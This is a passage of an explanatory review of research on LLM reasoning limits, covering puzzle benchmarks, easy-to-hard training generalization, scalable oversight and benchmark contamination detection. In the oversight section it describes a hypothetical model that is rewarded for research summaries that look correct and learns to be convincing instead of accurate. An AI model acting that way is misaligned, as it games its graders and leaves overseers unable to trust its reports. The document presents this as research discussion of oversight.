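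Asking for only a few moves at a time removes the length problem. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles of three to ten disks, with ten trials per size. Each new prompt began from the position the model had reached. According to The Decoder's summary, this worked reasonably well up to seven disks and failed consistently from about eight. The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns and discuss their moves. The pair struggled from four disks onwards, often making legal moves back and forth without progressing towards a solution.

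The stepwise test rules out the length of a single answer as the main cause. Accumulated mistakes could still be the main cause, because an eight-disk solution requires 255 correct moves no matter how many prompts it is split across.

*Give Me a Reason(ing) Model* quotes an informal replication that suggests another explanation for the shorter traces. The person who ran it observed that above about seven disks, Claude Sonnet stopped working through the individual moves in its trace. Instead, it described the puzzle and the algorithm, then wrote out the solution. A model that does this will produce a shorter trace on a larger puzzle, and will probably make mistakes earlier because it isn't writing down where the disks are. This is one person's observation of a few models, but it would account for both odd patterns in the Apple results without assuming a built-in limit on reasoning effort.

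### Unsolvable puzzles, and large ones that are easy

Lawsen's other main objection was correct. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat in all River Crossing puzzles with more than three pairs, but with that boat the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. They counted every failure on these impossible puzzles against the models. A two-person boat can get at most three pairs across, a three-person boat at most five, and a four-person boat any number.

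The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The paper's defence is that its conclusion still holds, because most models already failed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make a wrong move as early as the fourth crossing. The unsolvable puzzles therefore made the results look worse on the largest puzzles, but they did not cause the collapse.

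Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable crossings, with up to 100 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, which can get at most three pairs across the river, so the failure at three pairs may be specific to the models Apple tested. Gemini used the most tokens and succeeded least often on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

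Moving 100 pairs with a boat for four can be easier than moving five pairs with a boat for three. With a boat for four, every actor can stay with their agent, so the safety rule never comes into play. Two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back and fetches the next pair. Repeating these two crossings moves all 100 pairs in 197 trips. A boat for three cannot hold two pairs, so some pairs have to split up, and the solver must check at each crossing who is left with whom on both banks. A graph of accuracy against the number of pairs would mix these two kinds of puzzle, and the curve would depend on the number of pairs at which the evaluator switched boats.

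Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare the hard cases to a phase transition, a narrow band of difficult problems between two easier regions. Part of their explanation fails because they count puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-person boat as easier, though by their own rule those puzzles have no solution. Their data still support the narrower claim that the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

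The number of moves is also an unreliable measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about 100 moves but failed at River Crossing puzzles of about ten. They suggest that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web. Lawsen's explanation is that each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles offer many options at each step. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments do not distinguish between them.

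Blocks World had a similar fault. Its prompt asked for the shortest solution, though the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is a hard computational problem, while finding any solution is easy, so a model that followed the instructions faced a harder task than the one the simulator checked. The revised prompt asks only for a sequence of moves.

### What independent errors would look like

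Occasional errors alone can produce a steep fall in accuracy. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it solves 88% of seven-disk puzzles but only 2% of twelve-disk ones. Lawsen's comment applies the same reasoning to tokens. At ten tokens per move, 99.99% accuracy per token gives about 99.9% accuracy per move.

If errors are independent, the chance of an error should be the same at move 20 of a five-disk puzzle as at move 20 of a ten-disk puzzle, and accuracy on one size should therefore predict accuracy on another. An evaluator can check both predictions.

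No single value of *p*, the accuracy per move, fits the Apple data for both five-disk and eight-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 98%, its accuracy per move was about 99.935%, and it should have solved about 85% of eight-disk puzzles. It solved almost none. If its first error instead came at around move 50 on average, its accuracy per move was about 98%, but then it should have solved only 53% of five-disk puzzles. The model must therefore have become less reliable at each move as the puzzle grew.

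Shojaee and colleagues also find it odd that Claude sometimes got more than 100 moves right with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because independent errors would also produce first mistakes at widely varying points, so a few early failures at twelve disks would be unsurprising.

They also tested whether random choice of tokens causes the collapse. Language models normally pick each token at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, a model always takes the most likely token. DeepSeek-R1 solved no eight-disk puzzles at temperature zero and 18.2% of them with normal sampling. The researchers concluded that randomness was not the main cause, and in these tests it even helped slightly. But errors can accumulate without randomness. If a model's most likely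 move at some position is wrong, it will fail there every time at temperature zero, while sampling will sometimes produce a correct move.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, observed repeated errors of this kind. They connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a program that carried out one Tower of Hanoi move at a time, blocked illegal moves and showed the new position. The models no longer had to keep track of the disks, and they could undo a bad move because every legal move is reversible. They nevertheless collapsed at smaller sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They fell into loops, and at eight disks a model that returned to an earlier position repeated its next moves about 40% of the time. The experiment used single runs of two models without extended thinking, so the exact sizes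 mean little, but independent errors would not produce such loops.

### Hard steps

In *LEAD* (March 2026), Pushkin and Abbé measured errors one step at a time. They gave the model a strategy that determines a good next move from the current position, which is more direct help than Apple's search procedure for Checker Jumping. Then they split the puzzle into separate requests, each of which contained only the current position and asked for one move and the resulting position. The requests left out the model's earlier work, so a long or mistaken history could not mislead it.

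On Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini made errors on at most 8% of attempts at any step, for puzzles of up to 12 disks. An error rate of 8% would normally ruin a solution of 4,095 moves. But when errors are scattered like this, voting can remove them. Suppose the evaluator repeats each request until one answer leads by *t* votes, and there is only one competing wrong answer. The right answer then wins with probability

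1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵗ).

For *p* = 92% and a lead of five votes, this is about 99.9995%, which is enough to complete 4,095 moves without an error 98% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé describe a 2025 study by Meyerson and colleagues, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, which used this kind of voting to solve Tower of Hanoi. Its success shows that a language model can solve long puzzles when the surrounding program divides the work and checks for disagreement.

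Checker Jumping was different because most steps had almost no errors, but a few had many. Once there were 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini got those few steps wrong more than half the time, and GPT-5.2 did so once there were 15. Voting makes errors on such steps more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time and voting continues until one answer leads by five votes, the right answer wins only 12% of the time. Each request starts from the position the model wrote last, so one wrong position spoils everything after it. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

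When the model made a mistake, it had usually chosen a correct move but written down the new board wrongly, most often by dropping or adding a checker in a long row of identical letters. In Tower of Hanoi every disk has its own number, which makes the position easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would reduce the errors, though they did not test this. If they are right, part of the collapse on this puzzle depends on how the board is written rather than on the logic of the game.

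They found that a model could often get a hard step right if it started a little earlier. On a puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right 50% of the time. It got the same step right 74% of the time when it started one step earlier and predicted two steps ahead, and every time when it started two steps earlier. Their method, LEAD, uses this finding. It first has the model predict the next step several times, and accepts the answer if all the predictions agree. Otherwise, it has the model write out eight steps at a time from both the current and the previous position, discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, and takes a vote on the disputed step.

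With LEAD, o4-mini solved 100% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour, 56% with 12 and 76% with 13. Isolated steps failed beyond 11, even with voting. The higher score at 13 than at 12 is another case in which a larger puzzle was not harder. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. With LEAD, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution at size 13, compared with about 460,000 for isolated steps.

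The hard steps differed from model to model, which supports one of Marcus's main arguments. He was concerned more with the lack of warning than with where the collapse came, since some models did well at six disks and failed by eight. A larger model may solve the eight-disk puzzle, but nobody can tell in advance which puzzle size it will fail on, so users have to test every case. One reason, from Pushkin and Abbé's results, is that a single unreliable step can stop a model that is nearly perfect on all the others, and tests of another model won't reveal where that step is.

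### Results from newer models

The models in the Apple study date from early 2025. The newer models that Utsho and colleagues tested still lost accuracy rapidly on large puzzles, but their traces shrank less consistently. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (April 2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds on Blocks World problems and uses more thinking tokens in proportion to the complexity of the plan.

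The study also examined summaries of Gemini's reasoning traces. In these, the model listed the blocks that had to come off each target block and dealt with them in order, following one chain of dependencies at a time. This resembles a standard search algorithm and would explain the steady growth in tokens. The evidence is indirect, because Google provides only summaries of the traces, which may omit guesses and false starts. Still, the growth in tokens shows that reasoning models do not always reduce their effort on larger problems.

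### Does writing a program count?

Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for reliable statistics. Listing all 32,767 moves would take more than 300,000 tokens. Lawsen concluded that the models understand the solution and that the Apple test had mainly measured their ability to write out every move.

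Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are standard and were probably in the training data, so producing one is weak evidence that a model can reason through a problem. They and Marcus compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, even though software could give the answer at once, because the teacher wants to know what they understand. Marcus adds that if models need code to solve the puzzles reliably, this supports his long-held view that AI should combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

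The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why we should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots have a code interpreter and internet access. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, is also not troubled by the Apple results. He cares whether the models are useful, especially with tools, and he finds them useful whether or not they can solve Tower of Hanoi.

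These positions conflict less than the tone of the debate suggests, because they concern different abilities. A model that writes a program has to describe the solution in general terms, while a model that lists the moves has to apply the solution correctly thousands of times. A company that wants a puzzle solved should allow the program, but a researcher who wants to know how long a model can reason without error should forbid it. The researcher should not then present the result as the limit of what an AI system can do.

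Describing a test as "with tools" is also too vague, because different tools leave different work to the model. Su and colleagues provided a program that carried out single moves but left every decision to the model, which did worse with the program than without it. A code interpreter carries out the repeated steps, so the model has to get the procedure right only once. Testing whether a model can devise a procedure as well as recall one would require a puzzle for which no solution program has been published. Shojaee and colleagues consider tools valuable in that case, when the solution code is unknown and the model has to work it out.

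## Does training on easy problems help with hard ones?

Training a model on easy problems often improves its results on harder ones of the same kind. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the training method, and it usually shrinks as the gap in difficulty grows. The Apple study could not measure this effect because it tested finished models whose training data is not public. In the experiments below, researchers ran the last stage of training themselves and measured how much it improved results on harder problems.

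### How the experiment works

A researcher divides problems into bands by difficulty, trains a copy of the model on one band and tests it on the others. For comparison, she also tests the model without this training, to see what it could already do, and a copy trained on hard problems, to see how much training could have achieved.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, combined the three scores into one measure, the Supervision Gap Recovered:

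SGR = (*Easy* − *Untrained*) / (*Hard* − *Untrained*).

Each term is the accuracy on hard test problems after training on easy problems, hard problems or none. If the untrained model scores 40%, the hard-trained copy 60% and the easy-trained copy 56%, then easy training recovers 16 of the 20 points gained by hard training, which is an SGR of 80%. A high SGR does not mean high accuracy, since the easy-trained copy still gets 44% of the hard problems wrong.

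### Two encouraging results from 2024

Hase and colleagues mainly tested Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on four sets of questions ranging from third-grade science to college mathematics and physics. They usually found an SGR between 70% and 100%, with little training. Some tests only put eight or ten solved examples in the model's prompt, and others used 160 examples to train a small add-on to the model.

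Hase and colleagues suggest that the easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, since a model can hardly learn college physics from ten high-school questions. They also found that trivially simple questions in the right format did not have the same effect, so learning how to format an answer does not by itself explain the result.

Training on easy questions helped less when the test questions were much harder. On college-level questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap and examples from third grade 57%. Easy data can still be the better choice, because experts are expensive and make mistakes on hard questions. When the researchers assumed that hard questions cost twice as much to label, spending the same budget on easy data gave better results on the hard test more often than not.

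Two months later, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, asked whether the ability to judge solutions carries over from easy problems to hard ones better than the ability to write them. They used MATH, a set of competition problems rated from level 1 to 5, and supplied solutions only for levels 1 to 3. They trained a generator, which writes solutions, and a reward model, which scores them, on these easier problems. Their main reward models scored each step separately. A hard problem has more steps than an easy one, but each step may be no harder to check.

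The reward model helped on problems harder than any it had trained on. The generator wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers took a vote among the answers, weighted by the reward model's scores. This beat an ordinary majority vote, and by more on the hard problems than on the easy ones. A reward model also helped with programming. With both models trained only on introductory problems, the generator solved 3.3% of interview-level problems when it wrote one program, and 10.7% when the reward model picked the best of 16.

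Sun and colleagues also used the reward model for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% on 500 test problems, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model trained on all five levels. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3 but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5, or about three more hard problems out of roughly 260.

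### Estimating difficulty from models' answers

Both studies relied mostly on people's judgement of difficulty, such as school grade or competition level. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, instead estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers from the same table of right and wrong answers. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

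A test taker with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance with one of difficulty 2. The chance depends only on ability minus difficulty, so a test taker with ability 3 also has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 2. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table.

If every test taker answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as the share of test takers who got them wrong. It is more useful when test takers answer different questions, because it can adjust for some questions having gone to weaker test takers. But it assumes that all test takers find the same questions hard. Pushkin and Abbé's results on Checker Jumping show that this assumption can fail, since the hard steps differed from model to model.

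Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of every question in six datasets, treating language models as the test takers. They took the models' results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They then sorted each dataset's questions by difficulty into ten bins of equal size.

| Dataset | Content | Models | Questions | Questions per bin |
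|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 5,611 | 1,170 | 117 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 4,354 | 5,250 | 525 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 5,870 | 1,319 | 132 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 4,437 | 1,324 | 132 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 4,359 | 12,032 | 1,203 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 4,433 | 756 | 76 |

Difficulty scores based on models' failures might apply only to those models. To check this, the researchers tested newer models from the Qwen3 family, which had not been used to estimate the scores. The Qwen3 models' accuracy also fell from the easiest bin to the hardest.

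### What happened across the ten bins

Kordi and colleagues trained seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers. They trained each copy of a model on a single bin, then compared its accuracy on the other nine bins with the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

Training helped most on bins adjacent to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, copies of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins, but their performance declined quickly from the middle of the scale upwards. Training on hard problems did not reliably help with easy ones either. On BBH, copies trained on the hardest bins did worse on easy questions than the untrained model. Training made almost no difference on ARC. On GSM8K, the benefits of training carried over to other bins moderately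 well in the Qwen models but hardly at all in the Llama models.

Individual scores are noisy because most datasets have few questions per bin. At 80% accuracy on 117 questions, the standard error is almost 4 percentage points, which could hide a small gain or produce a false loss. The overall pattern is more reliable because it recurs across datasets and model sizes.

### Human difficulty and model difficulty

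Kordi and colleagues also compared their difficulty scores with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps and answer length. Most correlations were weak. The strongest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for reasoning steps in GSM8K. But the correlation for reasoning steps in MATH was −0.08, and in MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers tended to be easier for models (−0.28).

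They conclude that human measures are poorly suited to studying language models. However, most of these measures, like the labels in Wu and colleagues' study, are not records of how people actually performed. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used such records, from 10,000 solvers for each New York Times Spelling Bee puzzle. Human difficulty correlated only modestly with how often models missed a word, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.42.

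*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found a similar mismatch in exam questions, where those that were hard for people were often trivial for models. Models' estimates of difficulty agreed much more with each other than with human results, and larger models were no better at estimating what people find hard.

### Why the studies disagree

Kordi et al. suggest that Hase et al. and Sun et al. overestimated how well training on easy problems carries over to hard ones, because they used human measures of difficulty and grouped problems into only two or three wide bands. If human labels poorly predict which questions are hard for a model, a "hard" test set will include many questions that are easy for it, and training on easy problems will appear to carry over further than it does.

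This explanation is only partly convincing, because Hase and colleagues also tried a model-based measure of difficulty and reported similar results. Their cut-offs for that measure were the 30th and 70th percentiles, roughly equivalent to comparing the bottom three of ten bins with the top three, so their easy and hard questions were far apart. However, bands this wide could still obscure a sharp decline on the very hardest questions.

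The two studies also used different baselines. Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compared training with no training. Suppose a model scores 70% on hard problems before training and 66% after training on either easy or hard ones. Easy data is then as good as hard data, even though both lower the score. This could easily happen with the models Kordi and colleagues used, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Hase and colleagues mainly used a model that had not, so it had more to gain from a few examples.

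The training method is probably the most important difference. Examples in a prompt leave the model's parameters unchanged, so they cannot damage what it has already learned. Kordi and colleagues updated all the parameters in five passes through each bin, and some bins had fewer than 100 problems.

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why the amount of data matters. It gives an upper bound on the test error with two main parts. One part grows in proportion to

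√(KL(*π*_train ‖ *π*_pre) / *n*),

where the KL term measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point and *n* is the number of training examples. The other part is the mismatch between training and test problems, which more examples of the same kind cannot reduce. Harder training data reduces the mismatch when the test is hard, but it may also force a larger change in the model. On this account, easy data can be the better choice when examples are few and hard data when they are plentiful. The bound itself does not prove that harder data requires a larger change.

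The evidence on training method is more direct. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same models and the same easy problems. Reinforcement learning generally improved accuracy on harder problems if the model had some initial ability. Supervised fine-tuning sometimes made the model less accurate on them than it was before training, as in Kordi and colleagues' results. The training method alone can therefore change whether easy problems help with hard ones, though nobody has yet varied the method, the difficulty measure and the width of the difficulty bands in one experiment.

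### Reinforcement learning on easy problems

Mordig and colleagues used arithmetic word problems from the MathGAP generator. The models trained on problems of one to five steps, and a program rewarded correct final answers in the right format. The table shows accuracy before and after training, first on five-step problems and then on longer ones.

| Model | 5 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 11–18 steps |
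|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% → 90% | 16% → 87% | 5% → 60% | 3% → 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% → 98% | 70% → 98% | 62% → 94% | 44% → 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 66% → 80% | 59% → 81% | 33% → 53% | 20% → 28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 98% → 98% | 94% → 95% | 83% → 88% | 69% → 75% |

All four models improved on problems longer than any they had trained on. The larger Llama model went from 44% to 87% on problems of 11 to 18 steps. The smaller one improved at every length, but its accuracy still fell from 90% at five steps to 27% on the longest problems. Training moved the decline to longer problems but did not remove it. Ordering the training problems from easy to hard did not consistently work better than a random order.

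This study had no copy trained on the longer problems, so it cannot show how much of the possible gain the easy training achieved. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, did include one. They trained agents, which are models that act step by step in an environment such as an online shop. A task counted as easy or hard according to how often a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters completed it before training. These are that model's success rates on the hard tasks, with the SGR calculated from them:

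| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy | Trained on hard | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 17.4% | 77.5% | 81.4% | 94% |
| SearchQA (questions with web search) | 10.4% | 21.1% | 27.0% | 64% |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 16.0% | 47.4% | 57.3% | 76% |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 21.4% | 89.7% | 94.6% | 93% |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid world) | 47.9% | 76.1% | 77.9% | 94% |

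These figures resemble the 2024 results, so the benefit can persist even when the difficulty labels come from a model. Much of what the agents learned may have been how to operate the environment, such as which commands the shop accepts, and those are the same for easy and hard tasks. The results in other environments fit this explanation. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average success by 15 to 65 points in the environment where it trained, but changed it by only −3 to +7 points elsewhere. After training in BabyAI, its score in WebShop fell from 28.6% to 10.3%.

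Training directly on hard problems is not always a good alternative. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, all its attempts earn the same reward and it has no success to learn from. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that easy and medium problems gave the largest and most stable gains, and that overly hard ones could teach a model to repeat answers or skip necessary calculations.

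On mathematics problems, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found meaningful improvement only on the easy subsets, even when the model trained on hard ones. Training on hard problems raised pass@k, but the model gradually forgot how to solve easy problems. These results probably differ from MathGAP's because the problems are difficult in different ways. A longer MathGAP problem needs more uses of a familiar rule, while a harder competition problem may need an idea the model has not learned.

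The difficulty of the training problems matters much less if a better model supplies the feedback. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own solutions and a teacher model shows which token it would have chosen at each step. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared training on 25,000 problems that the teacher always solved with training on 25,000 that it never solved. The students ended up almost equally accurate. Even grade-school problems gave over 80% of the usual gain on competition mathematics. The students seem to have learned the teacher's way of reasoning, which does not depend much on the particular problem.

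### The same procedure in another notation

A model that has learned a general procedure should be able to apply it to larger problems and to problems written in a different form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tests both with planning problems. For example, making coffee requires boiling water (5 minutes) and grinding beans (2 minutes) before brewing (4 minutes). If the first two steps can happen at the same time, the shortest total is 9 minutes. The paper presents each problem in ordinary language, as a graph of numbered steps, and as program code, and the same algorithm solves all three versions.

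One experiment trained Qwen models on 802 cases of complexity 14 or lower, where complexity is the number of steps and connections in the graph. Every training method improved accuracy on more complex cases in the same notation, except supervised fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. Reinforcement learning worked best. Accuracy still declined as complexity rose.

Training on graphs or code, by contrast, gave little or no reliable benefit on the same problems in ordinary language. A small model trained only on graphs did not treat the written version as a graph problem. It added up all the times, which would give 11 minutes in the coffee example. Success on larger cases is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a general procedure, because the skill may work only in the format used in training.

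Training on graphs still helped, but only once the model had also practised on ordinary language. Lin and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on ordinary language, and it solved 78.2% of the written problems. It solved 69.8% when all 80 steps were on ordinary language.

*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) found a similar limit when it tested models on problems increasingly different from their training problems. Reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning on close variants, but the advantage disappeared on distant ones.

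### Supervising work that people cannot grade

Companies train models partly on human demonstrations and judgements, which become unreliable when the work is too hard for people to check. Supervising models on such work is known as the problem of scalable oversight. One possible solution is easy-to-hard generalisation, in which people train a model on tasks they can grade and rely on its abilities carrying over to tasks they cannot. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) lists this alongside other approaches, such as having models debate each other. Hase and colleagues concluded that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought.

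For this purpose, human difficulty is the right measure to start from, since it determines what people can grade. But how well the training carries over may depend more on how difficult the tasks are for the model. Human and model difficulty are only loosely related, so a task that people cannot grade may be slightly harder for the model than the tasks it was trained on, or much harder, and we cannot tell which from the human labels.

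The experiments also had to use hard problems with known answers so that the researchers could measure success. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where even great human effort rarely produces a reliable answer. They also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions before. Distillation does not remove the need for supervision, because it requires a teacher model that already reasons well, and someone has to supervise that teacher's training.

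Much of the work that people want to supervise, such as safety research, has no answer that a program can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses training on a substitute task that people can grade, and argues that the substitute must stay closely tied to the real task when the model moves from training to use. Suppose graders reward a model for research summaries that look correct to them. On easy topics, most summaries that look correct are correct, so the model could learn either to be accurate or to be convincing. The results would differ only on hard topics, where the graders can no longer tell which it learned. The experiments with mathematics and planning problems do not test for this, because they rewarded actually correct answers.

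## Could the model have memorised the answer?

A hard test problem measures generalisation only if the model was not trained on it. Outside evaluators of commercial models usually can't check this, because few developers publish their training data.

Test items can contaminate the training data as exact copies, often with their answers, or as reworded copies. A model that learns to solve a reworded copy can also solve the test item. Scores also depend on practice, meaning training on many problems of the same type that don't match any test item. Practice is a legitimate way to learn, but a score that comes from it may be a poor guide to how well the model solves unfamiliar types of problem.

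| Remedy | Exact copies | Reworded copies | Practice on the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting matching text from the training data | Removes most | Removes few | No effect |
| Changing the numbers in a test item | Makes the stored answer wrong | Makes the stored answer wrong, but a learned method still works | No effect |
| Writing new items of the same kind | Removes them | Removes most | No effect |
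| Keeping the test private | Removes them while the secret holds | Leaves any that exist by chance | No effect |
| Generating instances from a very large space | Makes them very unlikely | Leaves those that differ only in labels | No effect |
| Asking unpublished research questions | Removes them | Removes most | Reduces its value |

### Searching the training data

A developer can search the training text for the test items. OpenAI checked whether the two shared any run of 13 words for GPT-3, and any string of 50 characters for GPT-4. Such a search finds a copy of the problem about Mia's pencils but misses the version in which Omar has crayons in boxes of a dozen.

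In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much these searches miss. They used Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, and searched 1% of its general training text and all the data from its later training stages. They turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and picked candidates from the 0.1% of texts closest to each test item. A language model then judged whether learning to solve each candidate would be enough to solve the test item.

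They found at least one reworded copy of every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these copies, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Filtering also missed some exact copies. One of Olmo 3's training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

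These figures depend on what counts as a copy. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its "copy" is another function that does the same. Any large collection of code will contain this standard exercise, so training on it could equally be called practice. The judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-copies in a hand-checked sample. At that rate, 500 candidates would produce up to 27 false matches per test item, so the CodeForces figure relies heavily on a second check by a stronger model. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they left most of the general training text unsearched, but false matches inflate them.

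*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) offers a faster method for searching very large text collections, and it also matches similar words. Its inexact search flagged 36 benchmark questions that exact search had missed, and the researchers then checked these by hand.

### How much do reworded copies raise scores?

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, accuracy rose from 66% to 86–88% on both halves, whether the copies were exact or reworded. Accuracy stayed flat on a related benchmark of detective stories, but the model scored close to chance there, so this is weak evidence that the gain was specific to MuSR.

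Adding exact copies of half the MBPP problems to the training data raised accuracy on that half from 46% to 63%, but only to 49% on the other half, as one would expect from memorisation. Reworded copies raised accuracy almost equally on the two halves, to 55% and 54%. They also raised accuracy on another programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks more like ordinary learning.

The researchers then tried a more realistic setup, training models on 10,000 examples that included four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained without the copies. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the comparison model got worse. The setup is also only somewhat realistic, because the copies made up 5% of the training examples. Still, the result shows that deleting every copy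 of a test item does not remove the advantage if copies of other items from the same benchmark remain.

### Statistical signs of familiarity

Evaluators without the training data can look for signs that the model was trained on a text. A language model assigns a probability to every token of a text, and training on the text raises those probabilities. A simple detector flags texts whose tokens have unusually high probabilities. Some texts are easy to predict even for a model that was not trained on them, so a detector called Zlib compares the token probabilities with how much a file-compression program can shrink the text.

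Researchers score detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random text from the training data above a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on texts from inside and outside Olmo 2's training data, matched for vocabulary and, where possible, quality and date. The best detectors, including Zlib, averaged only 0.68. Curated mathematics problems, such as those in GSM8K, were considerably easier to detect than other texts.

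A detector can seem to work well because the seen and unseen texts differ in some way other than whether the model has seen them. When the researchers stopped matching the two sets, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites earlier work in which a classifier reached a high AUC without using the model, because the unseen texts were newer than the seen ones.

Weak signs from single items can add up over a whole benchmark. An evaluator using dataset inference compares the benchmark with similar items that the model cannot have seen, then tests whether the benchmark is more familiar to the model than chance would explain. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested this method and two others on models from several families, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

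In one experiment, dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases. However, it needs unseen items of the same kind to compare with the test items, and any other difference between the two sets can look like familiarity. Another method, CoDeC, shows the model other items from the same dataset and checks whether this makes an item less predictable. If it does, that suggests the model already knows the dataset. In the same experiment, CoDeC flagged every set as seen, including the half that the models had not trained on.

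### Detection after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning weakens the usual signs that a model has seen a problem before, because it rewards the model's own solutions and doesn't necessarily make the official solution more predictable. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems and found that fine-tuning left a far stronger trace of those problems. Reinforcement learning did change the model's probabilities, but not specifically for the problems used in training.

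A model rewarded for solving a problem in training may settle on one route to the answer. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this to detect problems the model was trained on, in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*. Their method, Self-Critique, has the model solve a problem, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. It measures the model's uncertainty at each token of both solutions and compares the two patterns. Very similar patterns suggest that the model is repeating a route it learned in training.

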